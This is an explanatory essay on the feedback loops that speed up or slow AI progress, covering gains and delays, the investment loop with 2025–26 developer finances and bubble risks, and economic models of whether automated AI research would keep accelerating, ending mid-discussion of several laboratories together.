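# Feedback loops in AI development: what speeds it up, what slows it down, and how the two compare

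## What feedback loops are and which ones matter for AI

In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity alters others, which in turn alter the first. Some of these loops speed up AI development. Better AI systems bring in revenue and investment, which pay for still better systems. AI systems also write code and run experiments for the companies building their successors. Other loops slow progress. Accidents lead to laws, visible harm leads to public anger, and companies or governments that fear a race may agree to limit it. How fast AI advances depends partly on how strong each loop is and how soon it takes effect.

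Much of the vocabulary of feedback loops comes from system dynamics, a school of modelling that developed around Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2009), an introduction to the field, distinguishes reinforcing loops from balancing loops.

A reinforcing loop enlarges any change that enters it. Money in a savings account earns interest, the interest is added to the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. At 7% a year, the account doubles in about ten years. A reinforcing loop can also drive a decline. When soil washes away, fewer plants grow, so fewer roots hold the ground and more soil washes away. Reinforcing loops are also called positive feedback, even when the results are bad.

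A balancing loop, or negative feedback, counteracts change. Hot coffee loses heat to a cool room, quickly at first and then more slowly as the temperature difference shrinks. Iced coffee warms up in the same way, and both cups end up at room temperature.

### Gain, delay, saturation and threshold

Gain is the share of a change that comes back after one trip round a feedback loop. Suppose a company makes its AI systems 10% better, and these help its researchers find further improvements half as large, a gain of 0.5. That adds 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total approaches 20% but never exceeds it, ignoring the small extra from compounding. For any gain *g* below one, the total is the first improvement divided by 1 − *g*.

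At a gain of 0.9, the same 10% grows to 100%. At 0.95 it grows to 200%, so when the gain is close to 1, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the forecast. At a gain of exactly 1, every trip around the loop adds another 10% and the total has no limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the one before.

Delay is the time that one trip takes. With a gain of one half, the total reaches 17.5% after two trips. That takes two months if better systems help researchers after a month, but two years if a new model must first go through a year of training and testing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines the effect of this delay in a mathematical model of AI systems that help build their successors. In this model, more researchers or chips speed up the work within each trip, but they cannot make an improvement multiply arbitrarily fast. That would require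 a shorter wait between making an advance and benefiting from it in the next system.

Gain rarely stays constant. A loop saturates when it weakens as it grows, usually because it uses up something it needs, as when a virus runs out of people to infect or a product runs out of new buyers. Research can saturate too. In Burtsev's model, improvements get harder to find as an approach nears its limits, and the rising difficulty eventually outweighs the help that AI gives. Strong amplification then ends, at least until a new idea makes room for further improvement.

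Some loops do nothing until a quantity passes a threshold. A furnace stays off while the room is warm enough. A legislature may ignore a hundred small incidents and act within weeks of a large one. These loops are hard to study in advance because a long period without a response gives little information about how strong the eventual response will be.

### Why a strong correction can overshoot

A thermostat is set to 18°C in a room that the furnace warms by one degree every five minutes. If the thermostat reads the temperature instantly, the furnace stops at 18°C. If the reading lags by ten minutes, the room has already reached 20°C when the thermostat registers 18°C. A furnace three times as powerful would take it to 24°C, because the overshoot equals the rate of heating multiplied by the delay. The room then cools, the thermostat again registers the change late, and the temperature falls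 below 18°C before the furnace restarts.

Arithmetic like that used for the 10% improvement also shows that a balancing loop can be too strong for its delay. A balancing loop has a negative gain. If the gain is −0.5, an initial rise of 10% causes a fall of 5%, then a rise of 2.5%, and so on. The total settles near 6.7%, so the loop cancels a third of the original change. If the gain is −1.2, the 10% rise causes a fall of 12%, then a rise of 14.4%, and the swings grow each time around the loop.

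Meadows gives a less obvious example in the chapter *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*. A car dealer wants to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. She averages sales over five days before reacting, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. In a simulation, a lasting 10% rise in demand makes her stock swing between shortage and glut. She tries to fix this by making up shortfalls in two days instead of three, but the swings get much worse. They mostly die away when she takes six days instead. She had been reacting too strongly given the delivery delay, which she cannot shorten.

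Growing systems can also overshoot. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* explains that if the loop that limits a population acts late, the population can pass the level its surroundings support and then swing around it. Laws and safety standards for AI take time too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the interval between important new capabilities reaching users with the time institutions need to assess them and respond. If the interval is shorter, new capabilities arrive before the response to the last ones is ready. That need not be dangerous, since existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour or a developer may hold back the release. But when judging any restraint on AI, how late it acts matters as much as how strong it is.

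A balancing loop can also be too weak. On a cold night, a leaky house loses heat faster than a small furnace can replace it, and the room cools even though the thermostat works. Meadows calls this the loop's breakdown point. The dominant loop can change several times as conditions shift, so evidence about the loops' relative strength in one year may not hold in the next.

### Growth, acceleration and infinity

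Discussions of AI often treat three different things as one: growth, accelerating growth, and growth without bound in finite time.

A quantity that rises by the same percentage each year grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. Its growth rate is constant, although the yearly additions get bigger, which can look like acceleration. Here, accelerating growth means that the percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

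Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the difference between a feedback loop that sustains growth and one that accelerates it, using a simple system that reinvests a tenth of its output. At first, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and reinvesting two of them makes the inputs grow by 1%. If 400 units of input later yield 40, growth stays at 1%. If 400 units instead yield 80, and 800 yield 320, growth rises to 2% and then to 4%. Human population followed the accelerating pattern for most of the last two thousand years. By Forethought's rough figures, it took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. In practice, such acceleration ends when the system nears some physical limit, and growth tapers off.

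A quantity can grow at an ever-faster rate without becoming infinite on any date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish growth rates that rise without bound but are finite at every moment from output that becomes infinite within a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that the nth doubling takes 12/n months. Growth keeps accelerating, but the total time needed for the doublings increases without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5), infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, and the quantity becomes infinite at the end of that period.

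No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation in which one does has left out some limit. Growth could still be extremely fast before reaching that limit. The term "intelligence explosion" is used in both senses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Forethought uses it for AI progress that is rapid and accelerating. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely while expecting much the same future.

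A reinforcing loop guarantees none of the three. It does not even guarantee growth, because a balancing loop may be stronger. In 2007 the world had about 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and its population grew. Meadows points out that with the same births and 30 deaths per 1,000, it would have shrunk, even though the reinforcing loop, in which children grow up to have children, would still exist. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself."

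Such loops are not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips run better chip design tools, which help engineers design better chips. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that AI helps to improve AI, or from fast progress. Burtsev shows that heavy spending can produce rapid progress while the loop's contribution is fading, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone could see the difference in the pace of progress.

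### What goes into AI capability

Capability is what an AI system can do. It has no agreed unit. Two common but imperfect metrics are the length of the tasks a system can complete, which the research organisation METR measures, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests.

Most of today's leading systems gain their abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well on a vast number of examples and exercises. Training compute is the amount of computation this takes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

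Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It rises when researchers find better model designs or training methods. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on one basic measure of performance took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. That is an improvement of about two and a half times a year. In the simplest models of AI progress, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect.

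Data also matters, both the text and images a model first learns from and the exercises developers later use to refine it. Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data.

Researchers produce the improvements in efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Researchers also need experimental compute, which is the computation used to test ideas rather than to train a model for release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. AI systems that do research need additional computation to run.

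Extra money increases AI capability at very different speeds depending on what it is spent on. Developers can buy chips, data and researchers' time, but they can't buy new ideas directly, and power stations and chip factories take time to build.

### Elasticity and the strength of a loop

Elasticity is the percentage change in one of these quantities caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If 1% more experimental compute raises the pace of discovery by 0.4%, the elasticity is 0.4.

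Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% rise in AI capability raises research output by 0.3%, a 1% rise in research output raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 1.5%. The loop's strength is 0.3 × 1 × 1.5, or 0.45, so a 1% rise in capability leads to a further rise of about 0.45% after one pass through the loop.

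Because a loop's strength is the product of its links' elasticities, one weak link, which economists call a bottleneck, weakens the whole loop. If experiments are waiting for scarce chips and AI help raises research output by only 0.05%, the loop's strength drops to 0.075, even if the other links stay the same. A negative elasticity, such as the effect of tighter rules on the speed of releases, turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one if it is the only negative link.

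Several loops can pass through the same quantity. In the simplest case their strengths add, but their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. In an example from the climate science site RealClimate, a single feedback of one third makes the final response 1.5 times as large as it would be without feedback, and two such feedbacks make it three times as large. Loops that are modest on their own can therefore have a large effect together, and studying them one at a time will understate the total. The same holds across companies in Burtsev's model, where improvements that spread between laboratories can make the whole industry's progress self-amplifying even when no single laboratory's progress is.

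When the combined strength of the feedback loops passes a critical value, AI progress can keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, do not grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives such a condition for research and investment together. Accidents, politics and bargaining between rivals are harder to express as elasticities, but each still has a chain of causes, a strength and a delay.

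### The loops to be examined

- Investment (reinforcing): better AI raises revenue and investors' hopes, more money flows in, developers buy more chips and hire more researchers, and AI gets better.
- Research automation (reinforcing): better AI does more of the work of AI research, improvements come faster, and the next systems do still more of it.
- Complacency (reinforcing): releases go well, people relax their precautions, development speeds up, and further successes seem to justify having relaxed.
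- Regulation after accidents (balancing): more capable and widely used AI causes a serious accident, lawmakers impose rules, and the rules slow or redirect development.
- Public concern (balancing): AI disrupts more lives, voters worry, politicians respond with restrictions, and development slows.
- Agreement among rivals (balancing): AI advances until rivals fear the race itself, they negotiate limits that each can check, and all of them slow down.

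## How returns on AI attract more investment

In the investment loop, more capable AI increases revenue or raises investors' hopes, and the resulting revenue or investment pays for the chips, data and staff needed to build the next system. Wider use also produces more training data.

Each step in this loop can fail. A better system may not earn more if a rival sells an equally good one for less. Extra money buys few chips when chip factories are already running at full capacity, and extra chips may not much improve performance on the tasks that customers pay for.

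The loop can run through revenue, which comes only after customers adopt a system, or much faster through expectations, because investors can pay now for sales they expect years later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drawn on both. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic's sales were running at $4 billion a year in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from investors who valued the company at $965 billion. That valuation was about 19 times the $50 billion annual rate of sales that Anthropic had told investors it would exceed by the end of July.

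### One company and the whole economy

Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop both within a single company and across the whole economy. Within a company, a developer's revenue pays for its chips and data. One company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much. They call it self-evident that this company-level loop is already operating.

In the second version, better AI makes businesses across the economy more productive. GDP rises, and a larger economy can invest more in computing. Davidson and colleagues model the same effect, in which higher output pays for further research. Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to be slower, since many businesses must first change how they work.

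This feedback loop can be strong for a single company but weak across the economy. A developer that wins a customer from a rival has more to spend, but the industry as a whole does not. Developers also collect only part of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked for far more money to give up chatbots than companies earn from providing them. Those users are better off, but the extra value doesn't give developers more money to buy chips.

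### How strong the loop would have to be

Suppose that doubling a developer's compute raises its budget by 60%, and that the developer spends the whole increase on compute at unchanged prices. For changes this large, the elasticity is the ratio of the logarithms, log 1.6 divided by log 2, or about 0.68. Each round then multiplies compute by less than the one before: 2, 1.6, 1.38 and 1.24 in the first four rounds. Together these four rounds multiply compute by about 5.5, and further rounds bring the total towards a limit of about 8.6.

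If doubling compute instead raises the budget by 130%, the elasticity is about 1.2. Successive rounds then multiply compute by 2, 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3, and the boost keeps growing until something outside the calculation stops it. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, where doubling compute doubles the budget.

Cunningham and colleagues split this elasticity into its links. In words, their first economic term is:

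*budget's response to capability × (capability's response to training compute + capability's response to data)*

Each "response" is an elasticity. In the economy-wide version, GDP replaces the budget. The formula assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more investment in compute and data. If the term exceeds one, this loop can sustain acceleration even if algorithms don't improve.

A second term covers money spent on research. More experimental compute, and more compute for running AI researchers, lead to better algorithms. These raise capability, which raises the budget again:

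*budget's response to capability × capability's response to algorithmic efficiency × (discovery's response to experimental compute + discovery's response to compute for AI researchers) ÷ (1 − discovery's response to past progress)*

The divisor accounts for how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, discovery responds less to past progress, which makes the divisor larger and the whole term smaller. The paper's full condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds both economic terms to the loop in which AI improves AI research.

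Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate for one of these links, the response of capability to training compute. They put it at 6.5, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop through training compute to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double the budget, or raise it by about 17% per point. In the two examples above, each point raises the budget by about 11% in the first and 20% in the second. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so an upgrade of that size would have to give Anthropic about 17% more to spend than it would otherwise have had.

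Nobody has measured how much AI budgets grow in response to capability, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the quantities that still need credible estimates. Growth rates are a poor substitute. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI figures showing that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's stock of AI computing capacity 3.3-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92, which is close to one but is not a reliable estimate of the elasticity of revenue with respect to computing capacity. Revenue also rose because algorithms improved and customers found new uses for AI, and much of the money for chips came from investors before the revenue existed. The true elasticity could be well above or below 0.92.

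### What the developers earn and spend

OpenAI's reported revenue covered less than half of its spending in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts the company's 2025 spending at $34 billion.

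Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. In October 2026 the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier, while the operating loss fell to $693 million.

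| | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34bn | $20.9bn | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6bn | over $12.6bn | over $8bn | under 37% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $17.0bn | $0.7bn | 96% |

Both companies also reported far larger net losses, which are a misleading measure of their spending. Anthropic's was $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had issued notes that holders could convert into shares. As investors' expectations raised the company's value, the notes also became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

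OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $38.5 billion was mostly a non-cash charge. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts the loss at about $8 billion after excluding that charge, stock-based pay, computing credits from Microsoft and other non-cash items. By this measure, revenue covered about 60% of costs. But the credits bought real computing, so excluding them understates how much OpenAI relied on others. Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion, more than OpenAI's total revenue.

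### How much comes from outside

By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers were nearly covering its operating costs, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. But its expansion relied mainly on outside capital. The November share offering raised $91.6 billion before fees, and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Including the $65 billion from May, the two fundraisings brought in about $183 billion, 47 times the cash from operations in the first half.

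Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $518 billion of computing commitments that the company largely cannot cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Even at $50 billion a year, that is about ten years of revenue. To pay for them, Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing fast or investors to keep contributing.

OpenAI also depends on outside money. Early in 2026 it raised $122 billion, more than nine times its 2025 revenue. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the leading developers fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue. Anthropic's recent accounts suggest that revenue is starting to cover more of its day-to-day costs, but that it still relies on investors to fund growth.

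The large cloud companies, which own many of the data centres that AI developers rent, long paid for construction out of their profits. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), cites forecasts that capital spending by the biggest US technology companies could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. The ECB found that free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, turned negative in 2026 at most of the large US cloud companies, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). These companies increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall.

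Some of the outside capital comes from the industry's own suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in extra sales, the developer gets a bigger data centre, and both look more successful to investors, even though none of the money came from AI users. The investment is a good one if users later pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses money on its shares in the developer and also loses future orders.

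Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centres. Seven companies bought shares in Anthropic's private sale: the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, and the cloud companies Google and Microsoft. Their $26 billion was about a fifth of what Anthropic raised that month, so most of the money came from investors who do not obviously benefit from its orders. Microsoft likewise gave OpenAI computing credits, and OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns in its foreword that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

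### Small gains among AI's customers

So far, few businesses that use AI report producing or earning much more, which suggests that the economy-wide loop is not yet strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

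The effect on GDP also looks small. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI has added little to measured output relative to how much its measured capabilities have improved, and that there is little direct evidence of how much a given improvement in AI raises GDP.

Anthropic's sales can grow thirteenfold while the economy barely changes, because even $50 billion in sales is tiny compared with US output. Businesses may also need years to reorganise around a new technology before they profit from it. But companies won't keep raising their AI budgets indefinitely for tools that earn them nothing, so poor results for customers would eventually weaken the developers' own loop between returns and investment.

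### Whether the boom is a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices and investment that future earnings cannot justify. The best argument that AI is in one applies even if the technology works as well as people hope. If several companies each build enough data centres to serve the same future customers, the industry ends up with too many. Competition then pushes prices down, while the builders still owe their lenders the full amount. The ECB warns that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy.

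In the late-1990s telecoms boom, companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and many went bankrupt when customers came too slowly. Demand for the networks eventually caught up. A similar delay may do more harm in AI, because cables stay useful for decades, while new chips can make old ones uncompetitive in a few years.

The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on technology companies' balance sheets, and it draws parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). In the same review, the ECB says that valuations rest on ambitious earnings forecasts, which cheaper AI models could upset (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*). A 10% annual return on $5.5 trillion of spending would take $550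 billion of profit a year, about 42 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. This somewhat overstates the profit AI needs to earn, since part of the spending serves ordinary cloud computing and other products.

Optimists reply that demand is real and growing faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic's operations went from using cash to producing it within a year, even as the company grew. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The ECB accepts that the cloud companies' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. The technology analyst Dan Ives, quoted by Croucher, called selling "the wrong move" and blamed November's fall in share prices on panic.

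The accounts are good evidence that people want the product. Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of demand than Anthropic's, because Nvidia helps to fund some of its buyers. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offer price implied a value of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. The accounts do not show that the company is worth that much, or that all the planned data centres will be profitable. AI could well prove enormously useful and still bankrupt many of the people who financed it.

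### Limits on capital, chips and power

Even a justified boom runs into limits as it grows. The first is the supply of capital. The more a company borrows, the more it depends on lenders' confidence, and nervous lenders charge higher interest. When interest rates rise across the economy, each dollar of expected AI profit also justifies less spending today, because safe government bonds pay more. In November 2026 the US government was paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates.

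Limited chip supply weakens the link between money and compute. One developer can outbid another, but the industry cannot buy more chips than the factories make. In the earlier example, doubling compute raises budgets by 60%. If the extra demand pushes chip prices up by 20%, the larger budgets buy only 33% more compute, and the elasticity falls from 0.68 to about 0.42. High prices encourage companies to add factories, but these take years to build.

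Data centres also need electricity. Power stations and the lines that connect them take a long time to build, even with enough money, so a shortage of power lengthens the loop's delay. Croucher cites research by the Centre for Economic Policy Research that found data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Higher prices add to local opposition to new sites, which the industry tries to offset partly through political spending.

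The last limit is the size of the economy. Suppose AI investment is 2% of world output and doubles every year, while output grows by 3% a year. After five years, AI investment would take 55% of world output, and after six it would need more than 100%. Investment growth would have to slow long before then. Cunningham and colleagues call this running "out of GDP" and count it among the main arguments against lasting acceleration.

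Progress would continue even if AI spending could no longer take a larger share of GDP, because chips would still get better for the same money and researchers would still find more efficient algorithms. The spending limit would also rise if AI made the economy grow much faster, because the same share of output would buy more each year. The company-level loop can drive a few years of very fast growth by taking a larger share of the world's resources, but the economy-wide loop matters because only a faster-growing economy can keep enlarging the total.

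### When expectations fall

The same loop can run in reverse. If investors lose confidence, share prices fall and lenders charge higher interest. Developers and cloud companies then order fewer chips, so suppliers earn less and have less to invest in their customers. New systems improve more slowly, which gives investors a further reason to hold back.

Debt makes the reversal stronger. If a company has $100 billion of data centres and no debt, a 20% fall in their value costs its owners 20% of their stake. If it borrowed half the money to build them, the same fall costs its owners 40%, because the company still owes the full $50 billion. Lenders may then refuse to renew its loans, which forces it to cut spending.

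The first steps were partly visible in financial markets in autumn 2026. On October 30 the Nasdaq, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 3.5% as investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). Days later, voters backed limits on data centres. The wider S&P 500 index fell 4.4%, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to the votes. In the week of Anthropic's offering, the Nasdaq fell another 10%, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value.

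Yet Anthropic completed its record share sale that same week. Its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were still willing to fund at least one leading developer while selling shares in much of the rest of the industry. Prices also fell for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, including interest rates and the brief resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and share futures rebounded the following Monday. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how strongly lower expectations would reduce investment.

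Spending does not fall as soon as share prices do, because companies still have to pay for computing they cannot cancel and will finish many half-built data centres. These commitments delay the reversal but could also make it harsher, since companies bound by them have to cut other spending or borrow more on bad terms.

A smaller correction might help the boom last. Falling prices would then act as a balancing loop, restraining investment before it got too far ahead of demand. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager whom Croucher quotes, argues that slower spending would free up cash at the cloud companies and extend the cycle. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers.

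A crash would be much more likely to slow AI progress than to undo it. The trained models, the published research and the chips already in data centres would survive their owners' bankruptcy. New owners could buy the chips cheaply and keep using them, as happened with the telecoms networks. Fewer new chips would mean fewer experiments and smaller training runs, but developers could still use existing AI systems to help them get more from the computing power they had.

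## When AI research on AI would keep accelerating

In the research loop, better AI systems do more of the AI research, so the next improvements come sooner. This could speed up AI progress even without more money, chips or human researchers. But progress will keep speeding up only if AI systems get better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

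The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, with the first machine designing a second, which designs a third.

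Suppose each machine is 10% better at research than the one before, but each new improvement takes 20% more research than the last. Each generation then takes about 9% longer to build than the last, and progress slows down. If each improvement takes only 5% more research, each generation takes about 5% less time to build. Good's conclusion requires the second case, and he gave no reason to expect it. Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue that even full automation may not lead to an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some other input holds research back.

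### How quickly ideas get harder to find

To state the missing premise exactly, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as:

*growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β*

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of efficiency. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

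With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of AI software suggest the same is true there, so human research doesn't accelerate by itself.

The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, written *r*. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, *r* also equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every time research effort doubles, *r* is 1, because the extra effort exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. If efficiency quadruples instead, *r* is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past growth without knowing λ or β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional way to judge whether the research loop would keep accelerating.

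### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI adds a second path to Jones's model. More efficient algorithms produce more capable systems, which help to find still more efficient algorithms. With this path included, Cunningham and colleagues find that algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if:

*discovery's response to past progress + (discovery's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency) > 1*

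Discovery is the amount efficiency rises each month, and each response is an elasticity. The threshold is one because efficiency growth speeds up only if a 1% rise in efficiency raises monthly discovery by more than 1%. In Jones's notation, the first term, which is the contribution from past progress, is 1 − β. If β is 0.6, that term is 0.4, so the path through AI must contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed one.

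Discovery's response to capability is hard to observe directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into three factors:

*returns to research (r) × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1*

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at roughly 1, since algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and experimental compute have all grown about threefold a year. They set the last factor at 6.5, the figure they use for training compute, because doubling efficiency has the same effect in their model as doubling training compute. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. They think today's systems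 fall short of that.

This threshold depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year across all stages of training. If inputs still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to 7%.

If AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then the last two factors in the condition multiply to one, and progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.

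Full automation could also cause a large one-off jump in progress, whatever the value of *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates the size of the automated workforce from two figures. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to one working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people a frontier developer employs. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than today's. If *r* were below 1, progress would jump when this workforce arrived and then gradually slow.

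### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a similar threshold by a different route, with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It gives the size of the further improvement that each improvement in AI research capability leads to, after allowing for rising difficulty:

*reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ*

The recursive gain, *a*, is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system. It is low if AI-written code fails its tests or human reviewers cannot keep up. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. With *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, *a*χ/σ is 0.75, and an improvement's effects fade over successive development cycles. If a better review process raised χ to 0.9, *a*χ/σ would be 1.35 and the effects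 would grow.

This formula does not include the number of researchers or chips. Doubling them makes useful results arrive sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and in Burtsev's model the two effects cancel. A well-funded laboratory can therefore progress very fast with a reproduction number below one. A laboratory whose number has just passed one might not notice, because a number of 1.02 adds only 2% per cycle.

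A laboratory cannot remove the wait between development cycles by spending more money, either. At a reproduction number of 1.5, an improvement's effect grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however many chips the laboratory buys. The yearly limit is therefore 2.25-fold with a six-month cycle and about 130-fold with a one-month cycle.

Ord shows that if this wait sets a minimum time for each trip round the loop, AI capability can't become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many trips fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Capability could reach infinity only if the trips kept getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Growth can still accelerate when the trips don't shorten this way, and it doesn't need to accelerate to be dangerous, since a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

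### Several laboratories together

Two laboratories can be self-amplifying as a pair even if neither is on its own. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.8, so the effects of an improvement would fade if it worked alone. Because the two read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, an improvement of 10 units at one leads to a further 8 units there and 3 at the other. The next cycle's improvements therefore total 11 units, and the total keeps growing by 10% per cycle.

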